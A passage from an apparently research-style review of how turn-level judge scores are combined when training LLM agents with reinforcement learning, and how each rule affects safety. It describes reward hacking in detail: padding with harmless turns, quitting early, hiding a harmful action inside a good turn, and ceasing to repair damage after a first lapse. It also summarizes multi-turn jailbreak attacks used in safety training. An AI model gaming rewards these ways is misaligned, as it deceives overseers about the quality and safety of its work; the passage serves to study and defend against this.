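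A developer can also adjust the threshold for flagging a turn to the length of the trajectory. If the judge makes only small errors and every turn in a clean trajectory deserves 0.8, flagging no more than 5% of clean trajectories requires a threshold of about 0.54 for 10 turns, 0.49 for 50 and 0.47 for 100. These lower thresholds miss some real lapses. In a 50-turn trajectory, a turn that deserves 0.5 would score above the threshold about half the time. The adjustment also requires a good estimate of how the judge's errors are distributed, which is difficult to get because gross errors are rare.

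The remedy that needs the least compute may be to score the lowest turn again, which adds only one call to the judge per trajectory. Using this second score as the return for the whole trajectory gives a clean trajectory 0.8 on average, as it should. If the second score only replaces the first and the minimum is taken again, the second-lowest turn usually becomes the new minimum, and the expected value in the 50-turn example rises only from 0.58 to about 0.61.

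Rechecking also helps with false alarms if the second opinion is independent. If each opinion wrongly flags 1% of good turns, both would flag the same good turn once in 10,000 turns, or in about 0.5% of clean 50-turn trajectories. But requiring both to agree would also miss more real lapses, and a judge that catches 80% of them would then catch 64%. If the same model repeats its misreading, the second opinion adds nothing, so a different judge or a check of the files would help more.

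There is little direct evidence on these remedies for agents. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a method that averages the lowest tenth of an agent's step scores, using the model's own confidence as the score. On four sets of agent tasks, using this average to choose the best of eight attempts gave average success rates of 27.4% for one model and 55.8% for another, compared with 33.1% and 54.7% for choosing at random. Confidence is a poor substitute for a judge, so these results are better evidence about the scores than about the averaging.

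The other option is to improve the scores. Qiu and colleagues trained a judge that can run code to check an agent's work and gives half marks to errors that the agent can still correct. When the judge picked from 16 attempts, half marks raised the accuracy of the chosen attempts from 39.8% to 40.9%. The gain is small, but half marks suit the minimum particularly well, because a recoverable mistake no longer lowers it as much as an unrecoverable one.

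### Choosing among sampled solutions

Most comparisons of aggregation rules test best-of-N selection, which means picking the highest-scoring of several solutions to a problem, and don't involve training.

The minimum has long been used to combine step scores. *Let's Verify Step by Step* found almost no difference between the minimum and the product. Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method, replaced human labels with repeated completions. It used the minimum, according to the documentation of scorio, a software library for this kind of selection. The library's default is the score of the last step.

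Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, compared four rules. Their judge reads each solution forwards and backwards, so that later steps can expose an earlier mistake. They trained versions from three underlying models with three training objectives, and tested them on solutions from three other models to two sets of problems. Averaged over all 54 combinations, and over choices from 8 to 128 solutions, the accuracies were:

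| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mean | 47.45% |
| Minimum | 47.34% |
| Product | 47.01% |
| Maximum | 45.88% |

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless used the minimum for their main results, because one error invalidates a proof and earlier work had used it. This is reasonable when the difference is 0.11 points, but the experiment does not support preferring the minimum.

Nearly all of the mean's lead over the minimum comes from the smallest judge, which has 1 billion parameters. The mean leads by 0.30 points with that judge and by 0.05 with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, and it trails by 0.01 with the 7-billion-parameter judge. This pattern would be expected if weaker judges make more errors and those errors affect the minimum more than the mean. But the differences are tiny, and each judge was trained only once.

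Ding and colleagues compared the minimum with the last step, but not with the mean. When choosing among eight solutions, their stronger judge reached 70.1% using the minimum and 68.9% using the last step. Their weaker judge reached 69.1% using the minimum and 69.3% using the last step. Taking the most common answer, without a judge, gave 68.7%, and a perfect selector would have reached 75.7%. Changing the rule therefore affected the score about as much as having a judge did.

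Which rule looks best can also depend on the labels used to train the judge. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that using the last step's score worked poorly for judges trained on human labels but much better for judges trained on labels like Math-Shepherd's. Gadetsky and colleagues found little difference between rules for their judge, which used no labels. On one model's solutions, average accuracy was 40.7% with the last step's score and 40.6% with the product of all the steps' scores.

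Oh and colleagues tried many ways of combining an agent's step scores. They scored each step by comparing how likely a model was to choose its words before and after reinforcement learning. The lowest step score worked well for choosing among eight attempts at airline customer-service tasks, while an average over steps worked best for predicting whether an attempt would succeed. The best combination varied by task and model, and the researchers chose it separately for each. The minimum and the mean may therefore suit different uses of the same scores.

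### Why good selection need not mean good training

The solutions in Zhang and colleagues' test average about three steps. With the judge from the first example, the expected minimum over three steps is 0.72, so the bias is about a third of what it is at 50 turns. A rule can therefore do well on short solutions without being tested against the larger bias that occurs in long agent tasks.

False alarms also do less harm in selection than in training. If four of eight attempts are clean and each clean attempt has a 40% chance of a false alarm, all four will have one only about 2.5% of the time. Otherwise at least one clean attempt keeps a high score, and selection needs only one. Training uses all eight attempts, and every false alarm pushes the agent away from something it did correctly.

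Undeserved high scores are the errors that matter most in selection, and they matter more as the number of candidates grows. For the 1-billion-parameter judge that reads only forwards, Zhang and colleagues report lower accuracy with 128 solutions than with 8 in all 18 settings, with a fall from 43.6% to 29.5% in one of them. *PRO-Step* (2026) found that two existing judges of answers based on retrieved documents also made worse choices as the candidates increased from 1 to 128. They often did worse than a majority vote because they gave high scores to plausible answers that the documents didn't support. In Qiu and colleagues' data-analysis tasks, performance with a 72-billion-parameter judge fell from 31.3% with 8 attempts to 29.1% with 16. Reinforcement learning uses many thousands of attempts, so overrated behaviour has far more chances to appear, and training then makes it more common.

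A judge can also be good at selecting correct answers but bad at scoring the steps that led to them. In an experiment in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, a judge trained on repeated completions was the best of four at selection, with 65.9% against 64.9% for a judge trained on human labels. At locating the first wrong step, however, it scored 40.1 out of 100, while the judge trained on human labels scored 56.5. The paper also found that many existing judges often give their lowest score to the step with the final answer. The lowest score from those judges is largely a guess about whether the answer is right, which is useful for selection but gives very little information for training about where an agent went wrong.

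*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) shows that two rules for combining step scores can reach similar final accuracy while choosing different solutions to many problems. Zheng applied different rules to the same step scores. With one judge, the product and the geometric mean chose different solutions to 121 of 500 easier problems, yet each got 447 right. On 500 harder problems, they disagreed 216 times and got 372 and 369 right, respectively.

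Zheng also deleted one necessary step from a solution, had the judge score the shortened version and put it back among 32 candidates. The deletion changed which solution was selected more often under the product than under the minimum, by about 10 percentage points on average over seven judges and two sets of problems. The geometric mean was about as stable as the minimum. The product's instability counts against it, and it tends to rise when a solution loses a step, but the test didn't include the arithmetic mean.

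Training results also depend heavily on the judge. *AgentPRM* (2025) used several judges to train a 3-billion-parameter agent with PPO on two simulated tasks. Learning was steady with the paper's own judge and unstable or slower with the others. Qiu and colleagues trained agents on an equal mixture of the final result and the mean step score, which worked better than the final result alone. They didn't try the minimum, so even this direct test of training doesn't show whether the minimum works better or worse than the mean.

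### An experiment with known noise

Researchers could separate the agent's mistakes from the judge's by starting with tasks in a simulated computer where a program can verify every serious lapse, such as a deleted file or a message to the wrong person. They would train one set of agents on exact turn scores and others on the same scores with added noise, at false-alarm rates from 0% to 10%. Each set would include agents trained on the mean, the minimum and a soft minimum, on tasks of about 10, 50 and 100 turns. The exact record of lapses would show at what false-alarm rate the minimum stops producing safer agents than the mean, and whether its agents start to take fewer turns or become more timid before that.

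A second measurement would show where real judges fall on that scale. Researchers could take clean trajectories of each length, insert one known lapse into half of them and have the judge score every turn. If, at 100 turns, the judge usually gave its lowest score to the inserted lapse and rarely scored any turn that low in the clean copies, noise would be a much weaker objection to using the minimum with that judge. Repeating the scoring with a different judge would show how many false alarms the two share, and so how much adding a second judge would help.

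## How agents can game each rule

An agent can raise its measured reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. It doesn't need to understand the rule to do this. If longer attempts happen to score higher, training makes them more common, and the agent ends up padding its work. Each rule for combining turn scores can be gamed in a different way, and most of these ways work even if the judge scores every turn correctly.

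### One shortcut per rule

If the reward is the sum of the turn scores, an agent can raise it by taking more turns. Twenty mediocre turns at 0.5 add up to 10, which beats the 8 from ten good turns at 0.8. *T1* (2026), which covers agents that work in a command-line terminal, describes a similar risk when the reward counts passed tests. The agent can prolong its attempts just to pass a few more tests, so the number of turns may grow out of control.

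Wan and colleagues average their step scores because a mean removes the reward for length itself. *rePIRL* (2026) uses average step rewards in part of its training to limit hacking. But an agent can still raise its mean by adding turns that score above it. Adding ninety harmless turns that score 0.9, such as rereading files, raises trajectory A's mean from 0.82 to 0.89. Adding just seven puts A ahead of a trajectory that scores 0.85 on every turn. The same padding doesn't raise the mean of a trajectory that already scores 0.9 on every turn, so padding helps most when a trajectory has low-scoring turns.

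With a 20% quantile, bad turns don't lower the reward as long as they make up less than a fifth of the trajectory. One deletion in ten turns has no effect, and neither do 19 in a hundred. A second deletion in ten turns would drop the quantile to 0.1, but one extra harmless turn raises it back to 0.9. After that, five more harmless turns are enough to offset each additional deletion.

Padding also dilutes the penalty for a bad turn under CVaR when it averages a fixed share of the turns, such as the worst 10%, because a longer run puts more turns into that average. Averaging a fixed number of turns, such as the worst two, avoids this, but then a third deletion no worse than the first two doesn't lower the reward.

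Extra turns can't raise a minimum, so an agent can game the worst-turn reward by stopping early. Suppose each turn has a 2% chance of scoring 0.1 and otherwise scores 0.9. The expected minimum is 0.88 after one turn, 0.75 after ten and 0.39 after fifty, so an agent that gives up after its first turn scores more than twice as much as one that finishes a 50-turn job. The "Thank you" that a model wrote instead of a solution during PURE's training is an extreme example. Multiplying the turn scores together favours short attempts even when no turn scores 0.1.

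A developer can give quitting its own low score, say 0.3. Attempting the 50-turn job then scores higher on average than quitting, but a 100-turn job has an expected minimum of 0.21, so quitting still scores higher there. Once any turn has scored 0.1, quitting doesn't lower the reward, because the minimum is already below 0.3.

The next table compares ten-turn trajectories in which each deletion scores 0.1 and every other turn scores 0.9. The last column shows trajectory A with 90 harmless turns added.

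| Rule | No deletion | One deletion (A) | Two | Six | One, plus 90 harmless turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 89.2 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| 20% quantile | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The worst-turn reward is the easiest to game, because giving up takes one action, while padding to raise the average takes time and computing power. Giving up is also the easiest shortcut to notice, because a user can see that the job is unfinished. A reward for completing the task makes giving up much less attractive.

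An agent can also hide a bad action among good ones if the system allows several tool calls in one turn. If the judge scores the turn by its average quality, a deletion that would score 0.1 alone becomes part of a turn that scores about 0.7 when bundled with three good actions, and the minimum rises to match. Scoring each tool call separately would prevent this, as would telling the judge to score a turn by its worst action.

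### After the first lapse

Suppose the agent deletes the file on turn 5 and has five turns left. It could restore the file from a backup, tell the user what happened and finish the job, or it could delete five more files. The minimum is 0.1 either way, and only a turn that scores below 0.1 can change it, so the agent has no incentive to repair the damage or to avoid deleting more files. Under the sum, it would earn 8.2 for repairing the damage and finishing the job, and 4.2 for deleting more files.

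Economists call the missing incentive marginal deterrence, meaning that a worse crime should bring a worse penalty. Stigler (1974) gives two examples in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*. If the state executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, the penalty gives an attacker no reason to stop short of murder. Similarly, a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000.

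The minimum resembles Stigler's examples closely but not exactly, because a worse act still lowers the reward if the judge's scale has room below the score of the first lapse. If the lowest score falls from 0.1 to 0, for example, the reward drops by 0.1. The minimum does not deter further harm of the same or lesser severity. T²-GRPO's veto is closer to Stigler's examples because it ignores severity.

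Stigler adds that punishing innocent people also weakens deterrence, because people then gain less by obeying the law. A judge's false alarms similarly weaken deterrence under the minimum rule. If 1% of good turns wrongly get the same low score as a lapse, a real lapse in a 50-turn attempt lowers the minimum only when none of the other 49 turns has a false alarm. That happens 61% of the time, so false alarms reduce the expected penalty for a lapse by about two-fifths.

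After a lapse, the minimum neither encourages nor discourages further harm, so the agent's behaviour depends on its earlier training and on what it learned from attempts without lapses. This becomes dangerous when a developer also rewards finishing the task. If skipping a confirmation makes success five percentage points more likely, an agent that has already lapsed gains by skipping it, and the minimum adds no penalty to offset the gain.

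### Padding in practice

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed a model gaming the sum of step scores in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B, which is now an old model, on mathematical problems with PPO, rewarding correct answers and adding a process reward model's score for every step. The model learned to write many short steps that did nothing. In one solution, it followed some sensible steps with others that contained only an emoji or a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing". The process reward model gave each of these only 0.12 to 0.20, but the total reached 146.42. A correct answer earned 5, so about 40 meaningless steps earned as much as solving the problem.

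They tried two ways to limit the total. Clipping replaces each score $r_k$ with

$$\min(r_k-\eta,\,0),$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold. Steps at or above the threshold get zero, and worse steps get a penalty, so extra steps can't raise the total. Differencing gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The last step gets no process reward, and the second-to-last keeps its full score. The rewards from any earlier step onward then add up to that step's own score, however many steps follow.

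The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set when the model always picks its most likely next word.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| Plus summed step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.16% |
| Plus normalized step scores, after five passes | 12.36% |
| Plus clipped scores | 30.30% |
| Plus differenced scores | 30.68% |
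| Plus clipped and differenced scores | 31.44% |

Clipping and differencing both prevented the collapse, but the step scores then added little. On the six models that Gao and colleagues tested, using the two together changed accuracy by less than one point compared with rewarding correct answers alone, and accuracy fell on one model. The study also provides some evidence that padding can game the mean. When the researchers repeated the last sentence of a correct solution enough times, its average score rose.

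Clipping keeps the marginal deterrence that the minimum loses and, unlike the sum, doesn't reward padding, though the experiment didn't test this. With a threshold of 0.7, a clean trajectory scores 0, trajectory A scores −0.6 and a trajectory with six deletions scores −3.6. Each further deletion lowers the total by another 0.6, and padding doesn't change it. Economics also offers some support for leaving small faults unpunished. *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) analyzes how an authority should set penalties when people can choose how much harm to do, and concludes that some very minor acts should be legal.

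Clipping still gives no credit for repair, and an agent can get the highest possible total, zero, by doing nothing. Clipping therefore needs a separate task reward, and the developer has to decide how much task success offsets one deletion. Noise can also bring back the incentive to stop early. If the correct score for a good turn is 0.8 and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, clipping at 0.7 lowers a clean trajectory's total by about 0.008 per turn on average. Over 100 turns, the reduction is about 0.8, which is more than the penalty for a deletion.

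Differencing works less well for agents. If five turns score 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, their differenced rewards are 0.2, −0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the score of the first turn. Basic GRPO uses only this total, so the lapse on turn 4 would not change the reward. A method that credits each turn with the rewards from that point onward would give turn 4 a credit of 0.1, but a lapse on the last turn would still have no effect.

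### Longer attempts without a sum

Giving each turn its own credit doesn't necessarily prevent padding. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on film-trailer editing tasks, from choosing shots to polishing a finished cut. One version learned only from the quality of the result. Another also learned from a judge's score for each turn, compared with the scores for the same-numbered turn in other attempts, as in *MTDrive*. The judge's part of the advantage had a weight of 0.5.

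At first, the turn scores encouraged useful habits, such as looking at the footage before cutting it. Later, the scores kept rising while the results got worse. The agents called more and more tools to gather evidence and often ran out of budget before delivering anything. In a third version, the researchers reduced the weight on turn scores to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50.

| Training signal | Turns | Tool calls | Attempts cut off | Average score |
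|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3% | 0.413 |
| Result and turn scores, fixed weight | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1% | 0.334 |
| Result and turn scores, weight reduced to zero | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2% | 0.447 |

This is good evidence that padding can appear in long agent tasks even when nobody adds up the turn scores. Each inspection looked reasonable by itself, and the judge's scores didn't account for the harm of never finishing. Even so, on the longest task, polishing the cut, the fixed weight scored 0.239 and the reduced weight scored 0.293, compared with 0.201 for the result alone.

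Reducing the weight makes sense when turn scores are only meant to teach useful habits. It works less well for safety, because the agent would stop receiving penalties for harmful turns halfway through training. Zhao and colleagues also chose the schedule after seeing when the fixed-weight version began to decline, so another task might need a different schedule.

### When easy criteria make up for critical ones

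Two studies from September 2026 examine compensation between criteria for a single response. Neither combines turns, but the arithmetic is similar.

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical problems with the sum of three rewards, for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length, each worth up to 1. Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. A short, well-formatted wrong answer earned 2 points out of 3, and the model could produce one far more reliably than a correct answer. As these wrong answers became dominant, groups contained few correct attempts for GRPO to learn from.

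Average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% by the end. To fix this, the researchers raise the weight of any reward that is lagging, unstable or no longer improving. With these adaptive weights, accuracy was 60.7%.

The sum was only partly responsible, and the training method also mattered a great deal. With the same equal weights, PPO gave 54.3%, and a variant of GRPO that normalizes each reward separately gave 52.5%. Yuan and colleagues leave safety training to future work. Adaptive weights could be risky there, because they would shift weight from a high, stable safety score to whichever scores are lagging.

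*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the obvious fix of grouping criteria that must all hold. A language model checks medical advice against a checklist for each question, and the usual reward is a weighted sum of the criteria met. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on this sum raised its checklist score on test questions from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which measure whether the advice suits the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the prompt said only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

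The researchers had found the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, which was no larger than the change of about 1 point from a simple paraphrase.

They then trained models on several versions of the reward, with three runs each:

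| Reward | Physicians' criteria | Checklist score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| All criteria in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

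Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost under the sum. Shorter answers recovered almost nothing, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. But even the best version stayed far below the untrained model on the physicians' criteria. The reward still adds the groups' scores together, so a response can make up for failing one group by satisfying another.

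Partial credit did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, which suggests that a rule need not be strict to stop compensation. A single judgment of the whole checklist also reached 36.7. The important change seems to have been that the model could no longer earn points for each criterion separately. When all the criteria formed one group, every attempt received the same reward in about two-thirds of GRPO's groups of attempts, so the model could learn nothing from those groups. Taking the minimum can cause the same problem.

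The checklist results carry over to turns in one respect, which is that good scores on easy parts can hide failure on the part that matters. Hiding failure is probably easier with turns, because an agent can add turns to its trajectory, while a model can't add criteria to its checklist. The experiments offer no direct evidence about repair, since a single response has no later turns in which to fix a mistake.

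### Multiplying instead of adding

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, combine step quality by multiplication, with limits on how much any fault can cost. Their method first trains a model to reach more correct answers to mathematical problems. In a second stage, wrong answers get zero, and a language model sorts each step of a correct solution into one of five classes: useful, mechanical, redundant, needlessly backtracking or wrong. The reward is

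$$Q=S_u\;\prod_k(1-\lambda_k r_k)\;\frac{1}{1+\alpha\ln(N+1)},$$

where $S_u$ is the share of useful steps, $r_k$ is the share of steps with fault $k$ and $N$ is the number of steps. The weight $\lambda_k$ runs from 0.05 for mechanical steps to 0.40 for errors, and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

The researchers rejected a sum because brevity could then make up for poor reasoning, and a plain product because a single class of fault could reduce the whole reward to zero. With their formula, a short solution scores well only if its steps are also useful. A fault always leaves some of the reward, so further faults can still reduce it.

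However, the limits create a problem for safety. The penalties depend on shares of steps, so adding steps dilutes them, much as it dilutes a mean. If all the other steps are useful, one error lowers the reward by 14% in a ten-step solution but by only 1.4% in a 100-step solution. The length factor stops most padding. Two extra useful steps can slightly raise the reward for a five-step solution with one error, from 0.388 to 0.396, but beyond about seven steps the length factor lowers the reward more than dilution raises it.

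In tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 66.4% with the full formula, 60.9% without the penalties for faults and 63.3% without the length factor. Removing the length factor also made solutions about a third longer. So the parts seem to work together, but Liu and colleagues didn't compare the formula with a minimum or a mean. Much of the protection comes from giving wrong answers zero, which only works if a program can check the answer. An agent that completes its task after deleting a file would pass such a check. To protect the file, a developer would have to give zero for the deletion too, so the deletion would act as a veto.

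### Hints that can't change the best policy

Potential-based shaping approaches the problem differently. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out the method in 1999. The developer chooses a number $\Phi(s)$ that estimates how promising each situation is and gives the agent the change in that number after every turn. With a discount factor of 1, the extra reward is

$$F_t=\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

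The intermediate values cancel, so the extra rewards over a trajectory sum to the final potential minus the initial one. If every trajectory ends at a potential of zero, all attempts at the same task get the same extra total. The agent still gets guidance along the way, but it can't increase that total by padding, and the best policy stays the same.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes process reward models as a direct application of this idea, with the share of valid steps as the potential. That is true only if training rewards changes in the potential. Adding up raw step scores has no such guarantee, as Gao and colleagues' experiment showed.

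*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple version that subtracts a trajectory's average step score from each of its step scores. In trajectory A, each good turn would get 0.08 and the deletion −0.72, for a total of zero. The paper tests this method on about 84,000 stored solutions to 5,750 questions, with each step marked 1 or −1. The original step scores gave 86% of the correct solutions a lower total than the best-scoring solution to the same question. Differencing fixed most of these cases, but 13.5% of all solutions were wrong and still had the top total. Differencing leaves the first score in the total, so a wrong solution with a good first step can outscore a correct one with a bad first step. With the average subtracted, no wrong solution had the top total.

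That last result follows from the formula, since the step scores cancel and only the correctness of the answer remains. Forbes and colleagues report no training run, so they don't show whether the hints help a model learn. The hints would have no effect in basic GRPO, because they add up to zero.

The guarantee is also the method's main limitation for safety. If the original reward covers only task success, shaping can't give a lower score to an agent that deletes a file and finishes the job than to one that finishes without deleting anything. The original reward has to include the penalty for harm, as the minimum over turns, a clipped sum or a separate cost. Shaping can then add hints about progress without weakening that penalty.

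### Mixing the minimum with the mean

Hu and colleagues' mixture of the minimum and the mean restores some of the incentive that the minimum alone removes. With equal weights, a clean trajectory of ten turns at 0.9 scores 0.90 and trajectory A scores 0.46. Making a second deletion instead of a successful repair lowers the score to 0.42, and each further deletion lowers it by another 0.04.

That incentive is small and shrinks as trajectories get longer. In a 100-turn trajectory, each deletion after the first lowers the reward by only 0.004. When every attempt in a group has the same minimum, standard GRPO compensates by dividing by the standard deviation, but Hu and colleagues' version doesn't. In a group that also contains clean attempts, the minimum accounts for most of the differences in reward under either method.

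Padding gains an agent little under the mixture. Adding ninety harmless turns raises A from 0.46 to 0.50, still far below a clean trajectory. But the mixture doesn't penalize giving up early, since an agent that stops after one good turn scores 0.9 on both parts.

A clipped sum with a reward for finishing the task seems to leave fewer shortcuts than the mixture, but it depends more on choosing the threshold well. Combining several defences isn't necessarily safer. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every added shaping term gives a policy something new to exploit.

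### Testing the shortcuts

A developer could check for many of these shortcuts before training by editing stored trajectories, as the medical study did with answers. The edits would add harmless turns, cut off the ending, bundle several actions into one turn, add a second lapse, or repair the first. If adding harmless turns raises the reward, or adding a second lapse leaves it unchanged, the rule has a shortcut that the agent may learn during training. The check requires only calls to the judge and some arithmetic.

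Testing whether agents actually stop repairing damage would require a training experiment. Agents would work in a simulated computer with a program that records every deletion and backups that make repair possible. Researchers would train separate agents on the minimum, the mixture and a clipped sum, with the same reward for finishing the task. They would then start each agent just after a deletion in its own transcript and count how often it restored the file, told the user, abandoned the job or deleted something else. If agents trained on the minimum repaired the damage as often as the others, they would be carrying over good habits from clean attempts, and the lost incentive would matter much less than expected from the arithmetic.

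## Whether worst-turn and tail objectives make trained agents safer

SaFeR-Steer, the training method from Hu and colleagues, bears fairly directly on this question because it is meant to keep a model safe through a whole conversation. Its return is the mixture of the minimum and mean turn rewards, with weight $\lambda$ on the minimum.

### Training against an attacker that adapts

Hu and colleagues trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text. The attacks spread a harmful request over as many as ten turns. In one example, the user shows the model a picture of a hooded figure and asks what it depicts. The user then asks how such a person would break into a database and how he would avoid detection, and finally asks for the whole process in order. Before this training, the 3B model answered every question. Afterwards, it described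 the picture, declined the other requests and offered to talk about defences.

The model first imitates 12,934 dialogues in which other language models played the user and the assistant, and then trains with reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues kept a dialogue only if its lowest safety grade and its average helpfulness grade both passed a threshold, so the lowest safety grade affects training before reinforcement learning begins.

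GRPO then runs on 2,000 further dialogues, with five attempts at each. A "tutor" model grades every reply and writes the next attack in response. If the student refuses flatly, the tutor calls the refusal too rigid. If the student offers a safe alternative, the tutor accepts it and tries to reintroduce the harmful request as part of that alternative. If the student complies, the tutor asks for more detail.

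The tutor grades replies from 1 to 10. A flat refusal gets 8 for safety, and a 10 requires a refusal, a safe alternative and a follow-up question. Any reply with a safety grade of 4 or less gets the lowest grade for usefulness. This mostly prevents harmful but useful replies from earning a middling total.

### What removing the return changed

For testing, a different judge, GPT-5-nano, graded each reply for safety from −3 to 3. A dialogue passes on safety if its replies average at least 2.8, and helpfulness has a similar pass mark. The table gives the 3B model's pass rates, averaged over five test sets.

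| Version | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.6% | 27.1% |
| Imitation stage only | 41.6% | 57.6% |
| Full method | 55.5% | 70.2% |
| Without the minimum-and-mean return | 51.1% | 65.9% |
| Without adaptive attacks | 51.1% | 64.0% |
| Without the imitation stage | 24.5% | 42.4% |
| Both stages, single-turn data only | 17.1% | 32.4% |

Removing the return lowered safety by about 4.5 points and helpfulness by about as much. Safety fell on all five test sets, by 3.1 to 7.0 points. The scores don't include a measure of how much they vary between training runs.

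The test doesn't separate the effect of the minimum from that of the mean, because Hu and colleagues don't say what replaced the return, give the value of $\lambda$, or report results for other values. If the plain mean replaced the return, the 4.5 points measure the benefit of including the minimum. If each reply instead got credit only for its own score, they measure the benefit of scoring the dialogue as a whole, and the mean alone might have done just as well.

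Even on the most favourable reading, the minimum has a small effect compared with the rest of the method. Reinforcement learning raised safety by 13.9 points over the imitation stage, and 9.5 of those points remain without the special return. Training on multi-turn instead of single-turn dialogues added 38 points. The choice between minimum and mean can't explain the poor result with single-turn data, because the two are equal when there is only one score.

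The pass mark is an average, but it is so strict that a ten-turn dialogue can lose only 2 points in total. A reply graded −1, the mildest harmful grade, loses 4, so a single harmful reply fails any dialogue of ten turns or fewer. At these lengths the test is already close to a worst-turn test. However, the judge gives only a 2 to a correct refusal that moralizes, and three of those also fail a ten-turn dialogue. Some of the 4.5 points may therefore reflect how politely the model refused.

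### The worst turn before and after training

Hu and colleagues also report measures that focus on the worst turns, but only for the untrained models and the full method.

| Measure | 3B untrained | 3B trained | 7B untrained | 7B trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues with any unsafe turn | 82% | 32% | 68% | 28% |
| Average lowest safety grade | −1.23 | 1.31 | −0.62 | 1.54 |
| Dialogues that fail on the last turn | 56% | 3% | 44% | 3% |

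The whole method produced these large improvements, so they don't show how much the return contributed. The ablation suggests that most of the improvement came from other parts of the method.

In the last row, the trained 3B model almost never fails on the final turn, where an attack usually makes its real request, but about a third of its dialogues contain at least one unsafe turn. Most of the remaining lapses apparently come earlier, so a test that looked only at the final answer would miss them.

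The benefit also shrinks as dialogues get longer. On SafeMT, a separate set of multi-turn attacks, the 3B model gave in at the following rates:

| Dialogue length | Untrained | Trained | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 25.6% | 6.2% | 76% |
| 4 turns | 41.9% | 16.7% | 60% |
| 6 turns | 38.4% | 17.7% | 54% |
| 8 turns | 33.5% | 20.8% | 38% |

An agent's task can easily take 50 or 100 turns. The reduction may not hold at that length, whether or not the return includes a minimum.

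### Longer conversations, more failures

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied length directly in *CompanionSafe*, though they tested existing models and didn't compare training rewards. Ten models played AI companions in 1,300 scenarios, and another model played a user who pressed for some harmful behaviour, such as manipulation or encouragement of self-harm. The judge, which agreed closely with human labels (a kappa of 0.95), marked a dialogue unsafe if the companion clearly showed that behaviour at any point, so the score is a yes-or-no worst-turn measure.

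| Turns | Average of ten models | GPT-5.6 Luna (safest) | Qwen3-32B (least safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 1.2% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 19.7% | 3.5% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 25.1% | 5.1% | 51.3% |
| 7 | 28.1% | 5.4% | 57.9% |

A longer dialogue has more turns that can go wrong, so the share of unsafe dialogues would rise with length even if the risk per turn stayed the same. The rise alone therefore doesn't show that companions become less safe as a conversation goes on. If Qwen3-32B had an independent 23% chance of failing on every turn, 84% of its seven-turn dialogues would be unsafe. The actual figure is 58%, probably in part because some scenarios are much harder for it than others.

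The simulated user also seems to spread its attack over the available turns. The first reply was unsafe in roughly 5% of all seven-turn dialogues (16% of the unsafe ones), compared with 9.8% of one-turn dialogues. So dialogues of different lengths differ in the attacks themselves as well as in the number of turns.

A comparison of rewards can miss unsafe behavior if the test dialogues are too short. Of the unsafe seven-turn dialogues, 16% first became unsafe on turn 6 or 7, so a five-turn test would have missed them.

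### A tail that training could not fix

The evidence on tail objectives is less encouraging. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) worked with simulated robots and measured the worst tenth of trajectories, not the worst turns within one. In their example, a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 out of 100 attempts and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but its worst tenth averages 100. They call a policy tail-safe only if its worst tenth also averages 25 or less.

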